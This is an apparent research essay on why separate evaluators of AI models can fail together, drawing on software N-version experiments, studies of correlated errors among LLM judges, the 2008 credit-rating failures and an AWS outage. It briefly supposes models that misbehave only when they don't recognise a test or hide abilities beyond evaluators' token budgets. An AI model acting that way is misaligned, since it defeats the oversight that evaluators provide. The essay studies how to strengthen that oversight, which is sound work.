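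Safety engineers often correct this multiplication with the beta-factor model, which separates shared failures from individual ones. Suppose each evaluator fails with probability Q. A share β (beta) of those failures comes from a common cause that affects both evaluators at once, such as a flawed set of questions that both use. The remaining failures are each evaluator's own. Both fail if their own mistakes happen to coincide or if the common cause occurs, so the probability that both fail is about:

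((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is about 0.01% and the second is 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent evaluators. The second evaluator is still worth having, since one evaluator alone would fail 1% of the time. But the common cause accounts for more than 90% of the remaining risk. A third evaluator exposed to the same cause would reduce the total only to about 0.10%, because the risk can't fall below βQ however many evaluators there are.

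β is hard to estimate for AI evaluators. Nuclear analysts can estimate it from records of past failures, but a false pass that two AI evaluators share usually leaves no record. The model also seems to imply that β is zero if the evaluators have no tools, staff or questions in common. Software researchers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s and found it was wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

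The assumption came from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the program with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases, which differed between versions so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then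 ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

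Even versions written far apart failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version failed on all of them too. Using the California version to check the Virginia one would have caught none of its errors. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which is easy to do without copying from anyone.

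Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's problem was too small, its testing inadequate and its programming process casual. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair. They added that their critics had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the versions failed independently, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics also found that programs did not fail independently, using 20 other programs, in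 *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

The reply is convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have settled. Their data suggest that extra versions still help. A vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that these are averages and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

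The subject is topical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how people who work separately can still fail together. Its model describes programs and inputs, but it applies equally well to evaluators and faults.

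Let θ (theta) be the probability that an evaluator misses a particular fault in an AI model. It is low for obvious faults and high for subtle ones. If two evaluators work separately, the chance that both miss that fault is θ². The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of θ² over all faults:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average chance of a miss, so simple multiplication gives E[θ]². Var(θ), the variance, measures how much faults differ in how hard they are to find. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, so in practice simple multiplication gives too low an answer.

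Suppose 90% of faults are easy and each evaluator misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each evaluator misses 82% of them. Each evaluator then misses 10% of all faults (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). Two evaluators both miss 6.8% of faults (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), rather than the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all the faults they both miss are hard.

If the first evaluator misses a fault, the fault is probably hard to detect, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from 10% to 68%. An engineer who fitted the beta-factor model to these results would estimate β at about two thirds. The engineer might then look for a tool or supplier that the evaluators shared and find none.

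Adding evaluators of the same kind reduces missed faults only slowly. Ten together would still miss 1.4% of faults, more than two independent evaluators would. With three evaluators, 5.5% of faults get through if the developer acts on any one warning. If it goes with the majority, 9.3% get through, hardly better than with one evaluator, because most evaluators miss the hard faults and outvote any that find them. The drawback of acting on any single warning is that each extra evaluator can also raise a false alarm.

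Readers of a system card should therefore be careful about counting each reassuring result as separate evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that evaluators never report an ability that isn't there. If one evaluator finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. If a second, independent evaluator also finds nothing, it falls to 0.25%, but if the second evaluator has the same difficulties as the first, it falls only to 1.7%.

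Some faults may be hard for any evaluator to detect. A model may have an ability that appears only when it can use more tokens than evaluators usually allow, or it may misbehave only when it doesn't recognise a test. Two evaluators could write all their own tasks and software and still miss both faults.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same faults are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and considered teams that deliberately use different methods. A fault then has one difficulty under method A and another under method B, and the chance that both teams miss it is:

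E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same faults. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the faults that are hard for method A to find are easy for method B, and vice versa. Two evaluators can then miss fewer faults in common than they would if their misses were independent.

The table continues the example above. The first evaluator always misses 10% of faults, and only the second evaluator changes.

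| Second evaluator | Faults it misses alone | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, so the same faults are hard | 10% | 6.8% |
| Different method, half of the hard faults the same | 10% | 3.6% |
| Different method, hard faults overlap only by chance | 10% | 1% |
| Different method, no hard faults in common | 10% | 0.4% |
| Poor method that misses 40% of every kind of fault | 40% | 4% |

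The last row shows that an evaluator that misses four times as many faults as the first can still be a better second check than a copy of the first, because it finds 60% of the faults that the first finds hard. It would no longer be better if it missed more than 68% of those faults. Littlewood and colleagues warn more generally that a method can be very different from the first and still be a bad choice if it is bad enough on its own.

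They also doubt that anyone could rely on a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the two universities' programs in Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived. For AI evaluators, the realistic aim is probably to get from the first row of the table to the second or third.

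### Language models make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use one language model to judge whether another's answer is dangerous. Choosing a judge from a different company usually reduces shared errors only a little, according to measurements by several groups.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

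After adjusting for other differences such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. If this trend continues, replacing two weak graders with two strong ones would reduce total errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

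Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a larger Llama model's 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, graded against an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. All nine judges still showed the bias after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it extended to models outside the judge's own family.

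A larger panel of judges does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The standard for a correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

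effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that effective number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was also about two on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two answers.

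*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to any group of evaluators. If twelve evaluators were trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9, they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging their judgements still reduces random error to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The average is therefore steady and looks precise, but it is almost as biased as the judgement of any one of them.

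In the earlier example, an AI grader misses one dangerous answer in five. Adding a second grader with the same error rate would reduce the misses from 20% to 4% if the two graders' errors were independent. If their errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured, both graders would miss about 10% of the dangerous answers. The 10% figure is not a prediction, because Kohli's judges weren't looking for dangerous answers and some of them are now old.

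The newest of these studies, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), suggests that a grader's accuracy can matter more than its family. It measured how often two models both accept the same false statement, using simple classifiers called probes to read judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer that chose a second grader by family alone could easily end up with a worse pair.

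Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

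*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes more generally that if all the judges share an error, their scores and disagreements can't reveal it without an outside reference or further assumptions. For a safety test, that reference could be a sample of answers that human experts have graded, but not agreement between two AI graders.

### Choosing a second evaluator

A developer that wants protection against a false pass should ask what would make both evaluators wrong. The fact that they are separate companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. If two firms give a model the same token budget in similar simulated networks and use similar AI graders, the second will probably miss problems that the first had trouble detecting. An evaluator can also depend on the developer it is checking. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information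 from Anthropic, so a mistake in that information could have misled both METR and Anthropic.

A second evaluator could gather its evidence differently from the first. If the first ran an automated hacking test, the second could be a team of human specialists who work with the model for several weeks. If the first used a written biology exam, the second could observe whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with the model's help. If the worry is that the model recognises tests, the second evaluator could study records of the model's ordinary use, although these become available only after people have started using it.

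Mathematics and experience with software support using different methods, but none of the experiments compared organisations that evaluate AI, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. There is stronger evidence that using a different company is not enough, because researchers have measured this directly in the models that evaluators use as graders.

Repeating the first evaluator's method is still a good way to catch ordinary slips, such as a broken answer key that only the first evaluator used. In the example above, two evaluators with the same method would both miss an easy fault only 0.04% of the time, compared with 2% for one. Somebody has to check the repeat, though. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found a case in which the regrading of an AI test was itself wrong.

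A developer with money for several evaluators should spread them across methods. Littlewood and Miller proved that if five teams have three equally good methods available, and one success among the five is enough, it is better to divide the teams 2, 2 and 1 than 3, 1 and 1. However, keeping evaluators apart to prevent them from copying each other's errors also prevents them from warning each other about a faulty test. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

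Developers could measure how much two evaluators' blind spots overlap by giving both of them models with planted faults. Out of 100 planted faults, the evaluators in the example would both miss about seven if they shared a method and about one if they were independent. The test would reveal a large overlap, provided the planted faults were as hard to find as real ones.

Showing that the overlap is very small would take far more work. Based on a calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for software, a developer would need to plant about 4,600 faults, with none missed by both evaluators, to be 99% confident that the pair jointly misses no more than 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for life-critical systems that need extreme reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately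 written programs fail independently.

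## Comparison with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies do roughly the same job for investors that external evaluators do for the public. The agencies assess products that buyers can't easily judge, a few agencies issue most of the ratings, and the seller usually pays. In 2007 and 2008, thousands of their highest ratings turned out to be wrong at about the same time, so finance has a long record of what happens when many people rely on the same few judges.

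### What a rating agency does

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to default, in about twenty steps called notches. Investors call the upper part of the scale "investment grade" and the rest "junk". Investors once paid for ratings through subscriptions, but today the seller of the debt, called the issuer, usually pays.

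At the end of 2023, ten credit rating agencies were registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025). S&P had 49.96% of all outstanding ratings, Moody's 31.73%, Fitch 12.46%, and the other seven less than 6% combined.

| Type of debt or borrower | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 55.1% | 33.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Companies outside finance | 43.5% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
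| Insurance companies | 31.6% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 41.4% |
| Asset-backed securities | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 32.8% |
| All ratings, including other financial institutions | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

Government securities make up more than three quarters of all ratings. Excluding them lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from about 3,670 to about 2,300, and the three largest agencies' combined share from 94% to 79%. In insurance, the specialist A.M. Best has more ratings than any of those three.

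These figures count ratings, and many bonds have two or three. One agency's mistake can therefore affect a share of bonds larger than the agency's share of ratings.

### How the AAA ratings failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time, pooled them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided these claims into tranches. If some borrowers stopped paying, the junior tranche took the losses first, and the senior tranche lost money only after the tranches below it had been wiped out. A pool of risky loans could therefore produce a senior tranche that looked very safe. Banks also pooled tranches from many deals and divided the new pools into tranches, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

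Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

A senior tranche is safe only if the loans don't default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting, and a default loses the whole loan. The junior tranches absorb the first 20 defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if at least 21 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.08%.

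Suppose the economy is bad one time in five, and borrowers default more often when it is. Each loan's overall chance of defaulting can stay at 10% while the defaults become correlated.

| Default rate in good times | Default rate in bad times | Correlation between two loans' defaults | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 8.75% | 15% | 0.007 | 1.3% |
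| 7.5% | 20% | 0.03 | 8.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.11 | 19.7% |

The average number of defaults is 10 in every row. A correlation of 0.11 would be hard to notice in the records of a few good years, but here it makes the senior tranche about 240 times as likely to lose money. An analyst could estimate each borrower's risk correctly and still give the tranche a badly wrong rating.

The agencies' models underestimated how likely mortgages were to default together. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different states defaulted at the same time. Repackaging tranches of mortgage-backed securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) didn't reduce this risk, because tranches from different pools failed in the same downturn.

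In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading mortgage securities and CDOs, first by the hundred and then by the thousand. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counted 36,346 Moody's-rated tranches that were downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them, roughly 12,000, had been rated AAA. At a hearing on Moody's, Angelides (2010), the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, compared the agency to a product tester who finds that 90% of the toasters it rated as safe have caught fire. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on such products to junk.

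Moody's and S&P were separate companies with their own staff and models, so their failure was mostly a case of several raters making similar mistakes. Investors who insisted on two AAA ratings therefore got much less protection than two independent ratings would have given them. Similarly, a second AI evaluator that uses the first one's methods may miss the same faults.

The Senate subcommittee blamed the mistakes on inaccurate models, but also on the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, and a shortage of staff and other resources for rating and monitoring. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because an agency that earns more by approving a deal has less reason to question a model that approves it.

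### A coding error at Moody's

A smaller failure at Moody's more closely resembles what happened at Irregular, because it began with a specific technical mistake. In the summer of 2006, Moody's began working out how to rate a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO sold insurance against defaults by large companies, using borrowed exposure to increase its gains and losses. It promised investors an annual return about two percentage points above a supposedly risk-free rate for ten years. Moody's had no model for CPDOs, so it built one, and in September it gave the first CPDO its top rating.

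Moody's model for rating CPDOs contained a coding error. The SEC (2010) found that the error raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for 11 of the 12 CPDO issuers that Moody's rated that year. The twelfth was unaffected only because its structure was different. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

The error in the CPDO ratings was discovered in January 2007 because an investment bank's own model gave a different answer. The bank's deal team needed an explanation, and a Moody's analyst in New York went through the code to find one. Nobody had found the error by comparing the ratings with each other, since nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction.

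Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the existing ratings. One member of the committee responsible had written in an email that it would be better to minimise the effect on ratings than to allow even "a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against any downgrades. The notes were performing well, so it couldn't have justified lower ratings without admitting the error. It also considered Moody's reputation, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and its wish not to validate a competitor's criticism of them.

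The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions that had arisen in the meantime. The *Financial Times* made the error public in May, about 16 months after the analyst had found it. Moody's investigated, admitted in July that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers. The SEC didn't bring a fraud case, because the committee had met in Europe and it was unclear whether American law applied.

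Irregular behaved much better than Moody's once it knew about its own fault. It told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, whereas Moody's told nobody. But Irregular's fault had caused break-ins that its customers could find in their own transcripts, while the CPDO error had only made ratings too high. An AI evaluator that discovered a similar error in an old test would be tempted to keep quiet, as the Moody's committee was, particularly if the tested model had caused no trouble since its release.

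Correcting an evaluation result could also be harder in AI. Moody's could have changed its own ratings at any time, but an AI evaluator's result often appears in the developer's system card, so both organisations may have to agree to correct it.

### Where the comparison holds

The best-known similarity is that rating agencies and some AI evaluators take payment from the companies whose products they assess. The three largest rating agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to the Senate subcommittee's chairman. Irregular's customers are likewise the companies whose models it tests. The comparison is weaker for METR and UK AISI, which depend on developers for access but not for fees.

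Both fields also have few suppliers, partly because they need scarce experts, but rating agencies also benefit from rules and customs that name them. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, some bond indices ignore ratings from smaller agencies, and mutual funds, pension plans and insurers often name S&P and Moody's in their investment guidelines. An issuer that wants to sell to these investors has to hire the agencies they name, even if another agency would do a better job. AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet, but a law or insurance contract that required a test by a particular evaluator would protect that evaluator from competition in the same way.

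Moody's applied one model to every constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), much as an AI evaluator applies one harness to every client's model, so an error in either can affect every result. An investment bank exposed the error in Moody's model because it had built its own and had a reason to compare results. AI developers could provide a similar check, since they run many tests of their own. But the bank was trying to complete a deal and couldn't ignore the discrepancy, whereas a developer has less reason to investigate when an outside test gives a lower result than its own.

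### Where it breaks down

The damage in 2007 spread so far partly because laws and contracts required people to act on ratings. The Senate subcommittee noted that banks, insurers, pension funds and others had to hold assets with AAA or investment-grade ratings, which encouraged the agencies to give assets the ratings they needed to qualify. Regulators relied on the ratings too. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* quotes Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, as saying that many regulators, including her own agency, had assumed AAA securities would remain easy to sell. When the ratings fell, many holders had to react at once, and the market for mortgage securities and CDOs collapsed.

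Unlike credit ratings, AI evaluations trigger few automatic responses from investors or regulators, and developers often make no visible response even to a worrying finding. A shared error in AI testing could lead several developers to release models without adequate safeguards, but it wouldn't by itself force hundreds of institutions to act the same way at once.

AI evaluators also rarely give an overall grade. A credit rating reduces an agency's assessment of a bond to one symbol, which an investor can use without reading further. METR reports the length of tasks a model can complete, and SecureBio's exam produces a percentage. Someone still has to decide what these results mean for a release, so an error in one of them affects only one of several inputs to that decision.

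This difference is smaller when a developer has fixed a threshold in advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 on a biology test where OpenAI's threshold was 0.600. If a fault in the test had lowered the score by 0.08, it would have put Astra below a threshold it should have exceeded, much as a small error can move a bond from junk to investment grade. OpenAI used four such tests together, which reduced the effect of a fault in any one of them. Still, evaluations become more like credit ratings as developers tie more of them to thresholds.

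A decline in accuracy is harder to detect in AI evaluations than in credit ratings. Agencies rate enough bonds that researchers can count how many of each grade default, and bond prices provide another estimate of default risk every trading day. Economists can use this evidence to tell whether ratings have become less accurate. AI evaluators test a few dozen models a year. Nobody can observe most of the disasters they are trying to predict, and nobody would want to wait for disasters in order to check the predictions. If AI evaluations deteriorated as mortgage ratings did, there might be no equivalent of the default figures to reveal it.

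### Whether more competitors would help

Politicians and regulators had spent years calling for more competition among rating agencies when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the effects of that competition. Fitch gained more ground in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings in industries where competition was strong and where it was weak.

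One study found that the quality of credit ratings fell as competition from Fitch increased. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded on the bonds and worse at predicting defaults. Higher ratings alone could mean that borrowers had become safer, but that would not obviously explain why the other two measures worsened.

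*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson 2014) argues that competition among rating agencies was working as it normally does, by giving customers what they want. The customers are the issuers, who want high ratings rather than accurate ones. A new agency that is stricter than its rivals therefore serves investors better but is less useful to the issuers who pay it.

Issuers can also get inflated ratings without any agency being lenient. In what economists call ratings shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and publishes only the best. Even if each agency is right on average, random errors in the ratings will make the published one too high on average, and this bias grows with the number of agencies the issuer can ask.

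| Agencies the issuer asks | Average error in the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 notches too high |
| 3 | 0.85 notches too high |
| 5 | 1.16 notches too high |

These figures assume that the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed. If the product is so complicated that the typical error is two notches, every figure in the second column doubles. Shopping therefore does the most harm where expert opinion is most needed. It also reverses the usual argument for independent judges, because more disagreement gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from.

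The harm comes from hiding the other opinions. If the issuer had to publish all of them, investors could take the average, which would become more accurate with each additional agency. Even a partial rule would help, because when an issuer picks the best two ratings out of three and investors count the lower one, investors are using the middle opinion, which is right on average.

An agency may also deliberately relax its standards if it loses business whenever it is strict. The value of its reputation discourages this, because a good reputation brings in fees for years. More rivals can reduce the agency's share of those future fees, so it has less to lose by being lenient today.

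Developers could shop for evaluations too. A company might commission three tests of the same risk, leave out the least favourable, and still publish a system card without any false statements. A veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's October review would allow this, but a right to disclose redactions, which METR had in November, makes the omission much harder to hide.

Becker and Milbourn's result is disputed. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings would have changed anyway, and later work that controlled for lasting differences between industries found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. This objection is serious because Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. Becker and Milbourn's study is therefore better evidence that competition can fail to improve ratings than that it reliably makes them worse.

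The CPDO case is also evidence that rivals can be useful. A competitor had publicly criticised Moody's ratings of these products, and the criticism was embarrassing enough for the committee to discuss. The criticism didn't get the ratings corrected, but it gave investors a warning they would not have had if Moody's had been a monopoly. The investment bank's model was more useful than this criticism, although the bank wasn't competing to sell ratings.

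Newer evidence comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders make outside the public markets. Many of these loans have private ratings, which only the parties to the deal can see. In 2024, such ratings made up 42% of the 19,443 securities filings that US insurance regulators reviewed, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies lead this part of the market, issuing more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

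Insurance regulators compared private ratings with their own assessments and found that the smaller agencies' ratings were about three notches higher and the larger agencies' about two, according to *Financial Times* articles collected in an annex on the website of ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports another study in which private-credit ratings systematically understated the risk.

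The extra notch at the smaller agencies is consistent with newcomers winning business through generous ratings, though they may also rate different kinds of loans. But the established agencies also show a gap of about two notches, so replacing the newcomers with Moody's and S&P would remove only about a third of the smaller agencies' gap. Secrecy could explain part of the rest, since outsiders can't challenge a rating they can't see.

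The comparison suggests that it matters who chooses an AI evaluator and who sees the results. Five evaluators that compete to be hired by the same developer, and need its permission to publish, could give the public a more favorable impression of its models than one evaluator would. The public would get a more accurate impression from five evaluators that all publish their findings, provided they don't all miss the same problems.

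### What changed after 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, required rating agencies to set up, enforce and document effective controls over how they determine ratings, and made their boards responsible for overseeing those controls. It also required federal agencies to remove reliance on ratings from their rules. The Act gave American courts jurisdiction over some frauds committed abroad, the lack of which had stopped the SEC in the CPDO case. SEC staff now examine every registered rating agency each year and publish a summary of their findings.

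Congress left the payment system largely alone (Insurance Journal, 2011). Under one proposal, someone other than the issuer would have assigned an agency to each deal, ending ratings shopping for the products it covered. The SEC sent Congress a study of the idea in December 2012 (listed in its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), but issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. It also pointed out that the law bars the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models and methods. An examiner can therefore check whether an agency followed its own method but can't order it to use a better one.

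In its 2025 report, the SEC describes an examination that found a medium-sized agency had left out one or more of its own required methods when rating one borrower. The mistake lasted about five years, although several committees reviewed the rating in that time. The agency then required a senior analyst to confirm that each committee receives complete materials, which suggests that the committees had been relying on the same incomplete ones and so were not independent checks.

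The chair of a later committee discovered the mistake, and the agency reported itself to the SEC. This was clearly better than what Moody's did in 2007, though one case can't show that the law was responsible.

The old pressures persist. At a small agency, a senior employee who helped sell ratings told an analyst that many ratings needed action, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings but gave the employee a warning. The examiners thought another small agency's performance measures rewarded analysts for working as fast as possible regardless of quality. That agency has since dropped those measures.

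Concentration has fallen slowly. The three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023. Inside Mortgage Finance put the figure at 96% in the SEC's 2012 report. Their share of revenue fell from 94.1% in 2020 to 91.9% in 2023.

The change is larger in asset-backed securities, the category that includes mortgage pools. Two medium-sized agencies, DBRS and KBRA, now have about a third of the ratings in it. Part of the change occurred because DBRS reclassified a large number of its ratings from government securities to this category in 2023. But the SEC also found that both agencies had won meaningful shares of certain types of new deals.

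The big three still dominate in Britain, even though a rule there encourages issuers to consider small agencies. According to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, S&P had 34.87% of the market by revenue, Moody's 28.41% and Fitch 28.35%. Their combined share of 91.6% is almost the same as in the United States.

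## Comparison with cloud outages and shared software

Thousands of businesses may rent computers, storage and databases from the same cloud provider, so one mistake there can stop them all at once. A cloud outage is obvious within minutes, while a wrong credit rating may take years to be discovered. The cloud operator often publishes a detailed account of what went wrong, showing how a small error spread and what would have contained it.

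### An empty address record at Amazon

A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted its data centres in Northern Virginia for fourteen and a half hours, starting late on October 19, 2025. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and also disabled Signal, an unrelated messaging app, for hours.

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs look up DynamoDB's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS updates its addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and another called the Enactor puts the newest list into use. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

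AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of these copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor installed the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally installed its old list over the new one. It did not repeat the check.
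4. The second Enactor then deleted lists that were many versions out of date, including the one that had just come back into use.

DynamoDB's address record for Northern Virginia was now empty, and the deletion had left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes. AWS ran three Enactors for safety, but this conflict could not have occurred with only one.

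The other twelve hours of disruption came from further failures that the first one set off. AWS's system for renting out virtual servers used DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines underneath. It lost track of many of them during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, there were so many to register again that the attempts timed out and were requeued. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After they cleared the queue, a backlog in applying network settings left some new servers unable to connect. Automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service because they couldn't reach the servers behind it.

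### What separate regions did and didn't protect

AWS divides its data centres into regions, one of which is Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

Some customers elsewhere lost service anyway. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, an AWS product for analysing data, couldn't run queries in any region if they signed in through AWS's central account system, because Redshift was looking up their group memberships in Virginia. AWS calls this a defect, so the dependency on Virginia was presumably unintended. A customer in Frankfurt that had deliberately kept all its data in Germany had no obvious way to find out about it. Signal's users had even less reason to know that their messages depended on an Amazon database.

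AWS's customer support site failed in a different way. It switched to another region as planned, but customers still couldn't open support cases. The site was built to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. A backup designed to take over when a system stops responding may not help when the system returns wrong answers.

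The regions were also less independent than they looked. After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, which suggests that other regions had the same defect. Virginia failed alone because triggering the defect required an unlikely sequence of delays. If the trigger had been a particular date, or a bad file sent to every region, separate regions would have given little protection.

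The outage restarted a debate among engineers about running services in several regions or leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). Running in a second region costs money and would not have helped the Redshift users.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

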